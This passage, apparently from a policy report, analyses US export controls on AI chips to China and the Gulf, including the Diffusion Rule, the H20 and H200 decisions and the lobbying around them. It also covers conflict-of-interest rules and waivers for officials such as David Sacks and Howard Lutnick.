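The exemption depends partly on how a chip is marketed, which the manufacturer controls. The TPP limit of 4,800 prevents the worst abuse, since a company can't exempt an H100 by calling it a gaming chip. Nvidia's best gaming chip at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so it didn't qualify. Nvidia then released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

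For chips that narrowly miss the exemption, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. It covers gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the original RTX 4090, and data-centre chips in the lower tier. The procedure for a sale to China is as follows:

1. The exporter gets a written purchase order and notifies BIS before the first shipment under it.
2. BIS and other departments have 25 days to assess the risk to national security.
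3. If they don't object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and may ship. If they object, it has to apply for a licence.

The exception does not cover military buyers or uses. For countries that are not under an arms embargo, an exporter can use it without notifying anyone.

For China, the procedure works more like a quick licence application than a standing permission, because the government can stop any sale. It is a sensible compromise for chips of uncertain risk, because the government sees the sale in advance and the exporter gets an answer within a month. But BIS doesn't publish its answers, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats similar exporters alike.

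### Pre-approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

By 2024 the United States also required licences for powerful chips going to many countries outside China, including the Gulf states, because buyers there might resell or rent them to Chinese companies. Applications piled up, and in September 2024 BIS opened its "validated end user" programme to data centres. An operator applied once, and American officials examined its security, customers and ties to countries of concern. If they approved it, exporters could ship chips to it without separate licences, but the operator had to file reports and accept inspections. Data centres in China and other embargoed countries could not apply.

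In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration greatly expanded the controls with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions and quotas that varied by destination. The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, would have nearly free access, while China and other embargoed countries would still have none. Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, would each have a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the quota equals about 50,000 H100s, or half the number in a single large American data centre.

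Several exemptions softened the quota:

- A buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. These small orders didn't count towards the national quota, so most universities and ordinary companies would never have noticed the rule.
- Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies could import chips into those countries without a licence. They could also seek a single approval to build data centres elsewhere, on condition that no more than 25% of their computing power was outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies had to keep at least half at home.
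- Approved companies from middle-group countries could build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents each over two years, on top of the national quota.
- The rule also required licences to export the parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted open-weight models, whose parameters are already public. A closed model was exempt too if the best open model was more powerful.

The exemption for open-weight models was reasonable, since a licence can't keep secret what anyone can already download. But it also let developers avoid export control by publishing a model, even though publication gives a foreign government more than a licensed sale would.

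The approvals for allied firms would have strengthened the large American cloud companies abroad. A customer in a country with a small quota might have had little choice but to rent from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Stigler's theory of regulation suggests that those companies would support such a rule, yet Microsoft campaigned to change it.

### The campaign against the rule

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day the government announced it, and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. It argued that the quotas would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Oracle, a cloud company that was planning large data centres in Malaysia, predicted that the rule would be among the most destructive ever imposed on the American technology industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the government had announced the rule days before a change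 of president. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to lift the quotas for friendly countries. He called them a gift to China's AI industry, because buyers who could not rely on American supply would look elsewhere.

Anthropic was the main AI company on the other side. In April 2025 it proposed strengthening the rule by lowering the limit for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit, and by giving BIS more money for enforcement. It cited cases of chips hidden in a false pregnancy belly and among live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling.

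The critics were right that the quotas were crude. Switzerland and Poland were in the same group as countries with much closer links to China, and the rule gave them no obvious way to leave it. The critics' prediction about Chinese suppliers was weaker, because in 2025 China couldn't make enough AI chips for its own companies, let alone for export. The rule did address a real gap in the controls on sales to China, which are of little use if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in a neighbouring country.

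In mid-May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The industry got what it wanted, but its lobbying may not have been the deciding factor. The new administration had little reason to keep a rule that its predecessor had issued a week before leaving office. Trump was also touring the Gulf that week, and the rule's quotas would have obstructed chip deals with the United Arab Emirates.

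Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, explain in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* that the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations in 2026. The government enforced it for China and other countries of concern, and for companies based in China wherever they operated, but not for the rest of the world. For about eighteen months before the formal repeal in November 2026, exporters relied on an announcement that the government could have withdrawn at any time. Unlike a repeal, which has to state its legal effect precisely, this promise not to enforce the requirement gave exporters a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who made it.

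### The H20 ban and the revenue deal

While easing the rules for most of the world, the administration briefly tightened them for China. In early April 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that reportedly cost $1 million a head. On 9 April NPR reported that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 chip after Huang promised new American investment. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chip would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had to write off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

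Huang kept lobbying in public and in private. In July he met Trump, and days later Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes this as a quiet reversal after three months. Officials gave two main reasons: the chips were part of a wider truce in which China resumed exports of rare-earth materials, and sales would keep Chinese developers using American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

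In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD, which had a similar chip for China, would also have to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20% and that Huang had negotiated it down.

This was a bad precedent. A payment to the Treasury didn't reduce any danger the H20 posed to national security, and if the chip posed none, the government had no good reason to require a licence. The arrangement also gave officials a financial interest in approving exports they were supposed to judge on security grounds. Its legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging fees for licence applications. But neither company had much reason to sue over a deal that reopened its market, and competitors would have struggled to show that it harmed them.

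The deal produced little money. Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but faster memory. Its TPP of 15,824 is more than three times the 4,800 limit and 6.7 times that of the H20, which the government had banned eight months earlier.

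BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) left the 4,800 limit alone, so an H200 still needs a licence for China. It changed the review policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that meet the following conditions:

| Subject | Condition | Who supplies the evidence |
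|---|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | An independent American laboratory, which may test a sample from each shipment |
| Volume | Total TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau is at most 50% of the total for the same chip shipped to American customers since its launch | Exporter |
| American supply | Exports delay no existing or new American order for the exporter's advanced chips and divert no factory capacity from them | Exporter |
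| Use | No military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological use | Exporter |
| Remote access | The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists planned remote users with links to China, Russia or six other places | Buyer, through the exporter |
| Cloud services | The buyer doesn't pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | Buyer, through the exporter |
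| Site security | A description of how the buyer will protect the chips | Exporter |

BIS appears to have set the performance limit to fit existing products, whereas it usually sets a limit first and leaves companies to design chips below it. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the limit of 21,000. The rule's summary restricts the rule to chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026. The amended regulations don't contain that date, though, so a company might try to qualify with a later chip.

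The volume cap is less strict than it sounds. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since the launch, it could send 500,000 to China. That would be 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the national quota that the Diffusion Rule had set for India or Switzerland. The cap does usefully make it pointless for Nvidia to design a special Chinese version for this route, because a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero.

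The laboratory test is the only condition that depends on independent evidence. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The test only confirms that the chip is what the exporter says it is. Finding out who uses the chips after they reach a Chinese data centre is much harder than checking their performance, and for that BIS relies mostly on what the buyer tells the exporter. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications, but it doesn't say how American officials would inspect data centres in China.

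The supply condition gives officials wide discretion. Older chips such as the H200 compete with newer ones for memory and factory capacity, so in a tight market almost any production for China could delay an American order. Officials could refuse nearly every application if they read the condition strictly, but it restricts very little if they accept an exporter's assurance that it can serve everyone. This discretion matters because decisions on individual licences are confidential.

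BIS issued the rule without asking for comments and put it into effect on the day of publication. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

### A tariff in place of an export tax

The government still needed a lawful way to collect its 25%. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with performance limits close to those in the rule. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the new review policy covers only exports from the United States and requires the laboratory tests to take place there. As Flanagan and colleagues explain, chips bound for China would therefore presumably have to enter the United States first and be subject to the tariff. The government could then collect money on sales to China without formally taxing an export.

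The tariff does not apply to chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs or public bodies, or for consumer and civilian industrial uses outside data centres. The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses that help build the American technology supply chain. Most chips that stay in the country are therefore exempt. The tariff still applies to chips passing through on their way to China, which appear to be its target. It is legally neater than the 15% deal but open to the same objection, that it gives the government a financial interest in approvals.

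According to Flanagan and colleagues, China's government then reportedly told several Chinese companies that it would not approve imports of the H200 except in special cases, such as for universities and research institutes. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that it had earned no revenue from them yet and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

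### Whether sales create dependence or a rival

Nvidia's case for selling to China is mainly about software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to another company's chips takes time and money. Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers keep using CUDA, they will go on needing American chips and their work will run best on American systems. If they lose access, it says, they will have to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei will use the revenue from those sales to improve its chips and eventually sell them worldwide. Sales to China also help pay for Nvidia's research. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

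The most detailed reply is *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the day before Trump's announcement. It points out that China's main problem is making chips, not finding buyers for them. The institute estimated that the AI chips China made in 2026 would have only 1–2% of the total computing power of those made by the United States. Since Chinese companies would buy every chip Huawei could make, American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Huawei's. China's government also reserves part of the market for domestic chips regardless of US policy, so Huawei would keep its customers and its incentive to improve.

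The institute estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut this advantage to between 6.7 times and little more than parity. With H200s, Chinese developers could build training systems as powerful as the best American ones for about 50% more.

These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of the January rule. The institute assumed some smuggling in the scenarios with H200 sales but none in the scenario it compared them with, so part of the lost advantage comes from smuggling. Its most alarming figures also assume unlimited sales, but the rule caps them. The basic argument is still strong, because American sales would mainly displace Huawei's chips only after a large increase in Chinese production, and Nvidia has not shown that such an increase had happened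 by the time of the decision.

Nvidia's argument works better for the H20. The institute says the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. That implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C, about five times the H20's. A Chinese company that could get enough of Huawei's chips would have little reason to train a model on H20s, so H20 sales added less to what China could make itself. But the H20's fast memory was valuable for inference, and few companies could get enough of Huawei's chips.

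China's reluctance to import the chips weakens the arguments both for and against selling them. Nvidia can hardly make China dependent on its chips if the Chinese government blocks purchases for fear of that dependence, but if few chips get in, the sales can't do much to build up a rival either. China will most likely buy enough to fill the gaps in its own production and protect Huawei everywhere else, which would give it much of the benefit of the chips with little dependence on them.

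### Congress and the companies

Members of Congress who opposed the sales tried to limit the administration's discretion over them. In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Anthropic supported it, and so, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, did Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers. Both cloud companies stood to benefit from getting chips ahead of Chinese buyers. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist, and Huang lobbied against it in Washington. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill that December. A month later, BIS's supply condition included a similar requirement but let exporters certify their own compliance.

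The next attempt was the AI OVERWATCH Act, which as introduced would have let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips to China, much as it can with large arms sales. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that legislators had added it to the next defence bill in July 2026 and that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Warren objected that the companies' profits might override national security, and pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations.

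Her concern is fair even if everything Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, tells Trump is true. Huang could make his case directly to the president about whether his own product was dangerous, while critics of the sales had to rely on hearings and letters. A vote in Congress would make legislators take a public position, though Nvidia would still have influence. But Congress is slow and has little technical staff, and a committee could block a harmless sale to look tough on China. Reviewing only the largest licences would avoid some of these problems.

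The AI developers were less united than they had been over the Diffusion Rule. On 20 October 2026 Politico, citing congressional aides and lobbyists, reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict controls. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, compares this with OpenAI's public positions. In March 2025 the company told the administration it supported "strict export controls" on China. Its June 2026 proposal for a federal framework had a single line on strengthening export controls and didn't mention China. One lobbyist told Politico there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment". The Next Web, which published Stan's article, said it had not independently verified Politico's report.

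OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to avoid a fight with Nvidia, its main supplier. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI would lease. But Nvidia's money doesn't fully explain OpenAI's silence. Nvidia had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which still supported several of the chip bills and left a major technology trade group in September 2026 because the group wanted to weaken them. Anthropic depended less on Nvidia's chips, since it also used Google's and Amazon's, and it was already on worse terms with the White House. Fear of the president may therefore explain OpenAI's silence just as well as the company's ties to Nvidia do.

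The silence ended in November, as leaks about Huang turned members of both parties against Nvidia. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was supporting the effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described many Republicans as open to a stricter law. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accused Washington of protecting loopholes for China while claiming to want to win the AI race. OpenAI's arguments about China had hardly changed since October, but supporting the controls had become much less risky.

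## Officials with private stakes in AI: recusal, divestment and waivers

Officials who decide on chip exports, unlike the companies that lobby them, are supposed to set aside their own financial interests. In the United States, a federal criminal statute (18 U.S.C. 208) prohibits executive branch officials from working on matters that affect those interests. An official with a conflict must recuse (withdraw from the matter), divest (sell the asset), qualify for an exemption for small holdings, or get a written ethics waiver. The prohibition doesn't cover the president. Waivers allowed David Sacks, the White House's main adviser on AI in 2025, to keep hundreds of technology investments.

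### What Section 208 prohibits

*Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), a regulation from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics in the executive branch, defines the offence as taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that will have a "direct and predictable effect" on a financial interest the official knows about. The size of the gain or loss does not matter. Giving advice counts as taking part, according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, so an unpaid adviser who never signs anything can still break the law. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the violation is wilful.

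A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a distinct group of them. A regulation for meat-packing companies qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer doesn't. A chip export rule clearly qualifies because it affects a small group of chip makers. A national AI strategy is harder to classify because AI companies are a distinct group, but nearly every industry uses their products. An official could plausibly argue that the strategy is too broad to count.

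An official's interests also include those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an organisation the official works for, and anyone with whom the official is discussing a job. The interests of adult children do not count, which matters in the case of Howard Lutnick.

Section 208 also does not apply to the president or vice president, because Congress left them out of the statute's definition of "officer" and "employee". The Justice Department had already argued in 1974 that the law didn't cover them. The usual reason given is that a junior official can hand a file to a colleague, but nobody else can exercise the president's constitutional powers. Presidents still have to disclose their finances, and most recent ones before Donald Trump voluntarily sold assets or put them in trusts or simple funds.

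### An official who owns Nvidia shares

Some holdings are small enough for the official to ignore. The limits apply to the combined holdings of the official, spouse and minor children.

| Type of holding | Type of matter | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in public companies | A rule for a whole industry | $25,000 in any one affected company, and $50,000 in all of them |
| Shares in public companies | A licence or other case about particular companies | $15,000 in those companies, and $25,000 including others the case affects |
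| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | Either | $50,000 |
| Diversified funds | Either | None |
| Shares in private companies | Either | No exemption |

The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000. A copy of the regulation that Syfert stored in June 2026 still lists $15,000.

Suppose BIS asks an official to help draft a new performance limit for AI chips. The official owns $18,000 of Nvidia shares and $12,000 of AMD shares, and the official's spouse owns another $9,000 of Nvidia. The household has $27,000 in Nvidia and $39,000 in the two companies together. The total is below the combined limit of $50,000, but the Nvidia holding is above the $25,000 limit for one company, so the official can't work on the rule. Selling $2,000 of Nvidia shares would allow the official to do so.

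If BIS instead asks the official to review Nvidia's application to ship chips to one buyer, the lower limits apply. The household would have to cut its Nvidia holding to $15,000. If the decision would also affect AMD, perhaps because AMD wants the same customer, the two holdings together could not exceed $25,000, so the household would have to sell $14,000 of shares in all.

A rise in share price can also push an official's holding over a limit. Nvidia's share price rose almost thirteenfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, so $2,000 of shares at the start would have been worth more than $25,000 by the end. Once officials know that their holding is over the limit, they must stop working on the rule or sell the excess.

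The exemption for diversified funds is sensible but produces an odd result. Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500 in late 2025, so an official with $500,000 in an index fund indirectly owned about $40,000 of Nvidia and could still draft the rule. The official would gain as much from a favourable rule as someone with $40,000 of Nvidia shares, though the gain would be small compared with the rest of the fund. By contrast, even $1,000 of shares in a private AI start-up has no exemption, and these shares are often hard to sell, which is a common problem for people who come from the AI industry.

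The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* notes that federal law imposes no general duty to divest. An agency can still require it in a particular case. Officials who have to sell can usually defer the capital gains tax if they get a certificate first. Special government employees, who serve temporarily, can't defer it, so selling is more expensive for those with large gains.

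### Waivers and temporary officials

The person who appointed an official can waive the prohibition if they judge the official's stake too small to be likely to compromise the official's work. They must do so in writing, after full disclosure and before the official does any work on the matter. Under the regulation, they can consider factors including the dollar value of the stake, its share of the official's wealth, the importance of the official's role and the government's need for the official's services, but not statements about the official's good character.

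The test is easier to meet for members of federal advisory committees, because the agency only has to certify that its need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary by the ethics office, explains that agencies often combine a waiver for broad policy with recusal from cases about particular companies. An expert could then help write a rule for all chip makers but not decide on Nvidia's licence.

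The main weakness of the waiver process is that the person granting the waiver usually wants the official to do the job. The agency should consult the Office of Government Ethics "when practicable", but the office can't veto a waiver. The office receives a copy of the waiver, and the public can request one from the agency.

Many outside experts join the government as special government employees, temporary officials expected to work at most 130 days in any 365-day period. They can keep their private jobs and salaries, and most disclose their finances only to ethics officials. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* reported that Sacks would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but the conflict-of-interest rules would still apply to him.

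### Ian Hogarth

Britain faced a similar choice in June 2023, when it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. Despite these investments, Hogarth had criticised the industry, warning in the *Financial Times* that companies were racing towards "God-like AI". The taskforce had £100 million to study the risks of the most advanced models, and its work could affect the reputation of any company it tested.

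The government said that Hogarth would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and would recuse himself where his other investments created a conflict. Selling was the right remedy for the first group, because a chair who recused himself from every discussion of a leading AI developer could have done little of the job. Recusal made more sense for the many small companies that the taskforce would rarely discuss.

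Hogarth's arrangement depended on an agreement with his department, not on a criminal statute like Section 208, and outsiders had limited ways to check it. But it showed that an experienced AI investor would take a senior public job and sell the most relevant shares. Hogarth continued as chair when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November.

### The waivers for David Sacks

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and was an early executive at PayPal. Trump chose him as "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. A May 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) cites press reports that the transition team had scaled back the job because Sacks did not want to leave Craft. Sacks said he wanted to spend half his time on policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

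Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, at least $85 million of it his own. They had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks had shares in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood. He kept some stakes in private crypto companies through Craft.

The White House granted David Sacks a crypto ethics waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes it as covering matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". The waiver let him work on rules for the whole industry but didn't clear him to decide matters about individual companies. The White House acknowledged that his work could change the value of his investments, but reasoned that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies, at less than 3.8% of his investment assets, were too small to influence him.

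Sacks received a second waiver, for AI. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), the *New York Times* investigation that made his holdings a national issue, dates both waivers to March. The White House did not post the AI memo until 13 June. According to Axios (2025), the memo said Sacks was selling his stakes in leading AI developers and large cloud companies, such as xAI and Meta. As with the crypto waiver, the justification was that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence him.

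That reasoning is weak, because a small share of a fortune can be a lot of money. If Sacks's investment assets were worth $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million, or 760 times the $50,000 that an ordinary official may own in an industry while writing its rules. The regulation allows agencies to consider an official's total wealth, and a billionaire may well care less about $1 million than a junior lawyer does. But a test that depends mainly on percentages lets the richest officials keep the largest stakes. Warren also pointed out that Sacks's financial disclosure was confidential, so the public couldn't check the percentage.

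It is also unclear how much independent review the waivers received. Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the first waiver. By May the office's acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative. The crypto waiver said the White House had consulted the office but emphasised that the decision belonged to the White House.

### The count of 449 AI holdings

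The *Times* published its investigation on 30 November 2025. AlterNet's *'Tech bros out of control'* quotes the investigation's main finding, that Sacks had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in AI-linked companies that his policies could help "directly or indirectly". The *Times* reported that his filings classified 438 of the 449 as software or hardware companies, even though those companies advertised their AI products. It also said that he had sometimes recommended AI policies that conflicted with national security advice, which alarmed some of his colleagues.

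The count shows how much Sacks had invested in the industry, but not that he broke the law. By 2025 almost every software company had some tie to AI. Most of the 449 would gain only slightly, if at all, from a decision about chip exports, and Section 208 requires a direct and predictable effect. Still, the stakes would tend to rise together if the government kept regulation light, which weakens any argument from Sacks that nobody would distort national policy to help one small stake among hundreds. This shared exposure makes Craft's portfolio similar to a fund that concentrates on one industry, and the exemption for those funds stops at $50,000.

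Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that David Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" and "like a presidential pardon in advance" (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the campaign group Public Citizen called for him to step down. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said he was more worried about Sacks's judgement than about his conflicts.

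Sacks denied that he had benefited. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". His lawyers at Clare Locke, a defamation firm, wrote to the *Times* accusing it of setting out to find a conflict of interest that didn't exist. The newspaper stood by its reporting. Technology executives including Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended Sacks (Fortune, 2025).

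He has a fair point about the cost of selling, which critics tended not to mention. Someone who sold xAI shares in early 2025 probably gave up large gains. But he could still gain from policies that helped the investments he kept. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. That is hard to reconcile with the crypto waiver, which described the office's role as consulting. The waivers would also have been unnecessary if there were no conflicts.

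No public evidence shows that Sacks recommended a policy because of his investments. He had argued for light regulation for years and might have given Trump the same advice without them. But the waivers left him with a large financial reason to give that advice, without giving the public a good way to judge its size.

### The 130-day limit and his later role

Sacks's status as a temporary official depended on how many days he worked. In September 2025, eight members of Congress asked him for a count in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025). They calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said Sacks divided his weeks between Washington and California to stay within the 130-day limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar.

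That explanation could be true, but half of the year's roughly 250 working days is 125, only five below the limit. Under the ethics office's guidance, any day with more than trivial government work counts, even if the official is at home in San Francisco. Answering a few important emails on his California days could therefore have put him over the limit. An accurate daily log could settle the dispute quickly, but the White House had not published one.

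By June 2026 Sacks was no longer the White House AI czar, but he was still influential as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports his warning that America could lose a lead of six to nine months if it regulates too much. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) quotes him welcoming the June order on voluntary model reviews, which set a review period of 30 days instead of 90, because developers could then take part without delaying their models. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

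The new position may be legally easier for an investor to hold. The council is a federal advisory committee, so its temporary members can qualify for the easier waiver. They can also work on general rules that affect their private employer, as long as the rules don't affect it differently from its competitors. That exemption doesn't cover shares they own.

Craft also kept its links to AI politics. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, lists the defence company Anduril and the coding company Replit among Craft's investments. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that Craft's president and its chief operating officer were two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns for fewer restrictions on AI. Section 208 doesn't prevent an adviser's business partners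 from running such a group, but voters who see its advertisements would probably want to know about the connection.

### Howard Lutnick's family businesses

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, led the financial company Cantor Fitzgerald before joining the government. He agreed to give up his interests in Cantor and its affiliates and transferred them to trusts for his children. His sons Brandon and Kyle took over senior roles.

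One of the affiliates is Newmark, a property company that arranges leases and loans for data centres. Lutnick promotes data-centre construction, and his department decides which foreign data centres can buy American chips. Journalists and Democratic politicians have therefore asked whether his family profits from his decisions. They have asked similar questions about tariffs. In 2025 Senators Ron Wyden and Warren wrote to Cantor about a *Wired* report that it had offered to buy companies' rights to tariff refunds, which would have been a bet against tariffs that Lutnick defended. Cantor denied betting on tariffs. The Commerce Department has said that Lutnick has fully complied with his ethics agreement, including its rules on divestment and recusal.

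That may well be true, because Section 208 covers the interests of an official's minor children but not those of adult children. Under a separate ethics rule, officials are supposed to consider whether a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality when a close relative is involved in a case. But the rule applies mainly to cases involving particular parties, an agency can authorise the official to take part anyway, and breaking the rule isn't a crime.

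Transferring a stake to adult children is a poor substitute for selling it, because an official who gives up the profits will usually still want their children to do well. But forcing the whole family to sell a company with thousands of employees would be harsh, and adult children have their own careers. A reasonable compromise would require a secretary in this position to recuse from decisions that have a large effect on the family company, and to publish a list of those decisions.

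### The president's family and the Emirates

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a foreign investor in a Trump family company, is also connected to chip policy. The company, World Liberty Financial, is a crypto firm that the Trump family founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, now Trump's special envoy. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an investment company backed by Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's January 2025 inauguration, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The newspaper reported that about $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to the Witkoffs.

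Tahnoon is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. He also chairs G42, the country's main AI company, which wanted large numbers of the American chips that the Biden administration had restricted.

World Liberty gained a second large Emirati customer in May 2025. MGX, an investment fund that Tahnoon also chairs, used World Liberty's digital dollar to pay for a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty can invest the dollars that back it and keep the interest, which at 4% would be about $80 million a year. Two weeks later, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the Emirates announced a plan that could give the Emirates up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with about a fifth for G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

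The *Times* investigated the two deals of May 2025 and reported no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. Trump said he didn't know about the investment in World Liberty and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in the transaction and that it gave nobody influence over government policy. Section 208 does apply to Witkoff, and the White House said he took no part in official matters that could affect his finances.

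The administration had other reasons to approve the chips. It was abandoning Biden's quotas everywhere, wanted Gulf investment in American data centres, and hoped to keep the region from buying Chinese technology. Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, received an authorisation of the same size on the same day. This suggests the Emirates might have got their chips without investing in World Liberty.

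The conflict of interest is still serious. A foreign official bought almost half of the president's family company while seeking a decision from the president's government, and the public learned of it a year later. An ordinary BIS employee with $27,000 of Nvidia shares would have had to recuse themselves from the same decision. The Constitution forbids presidents to accept payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this covers business deals. The first lawsuits against Trump on the question ended in 2021 without settling it.

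WHYY's *Documenting corruption in the Trump White House* introduces an interview with the *Times* reporter Eric Lipton, who has tracked some 3,700 stock trades by President Trump since 2025. It also cites estimates that Trump's family has made $2 billion to $4 billion in his second term. The White House denies that Trump has any conflicts of interest, and says that his children manage his businesses and outside managers choose his investments. If outside managers do choose the shares, he is less likely to have traded on inside knowledge, but he can still see from his own disclosures which companies he holds shares in.

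### Moving between government and AI companies

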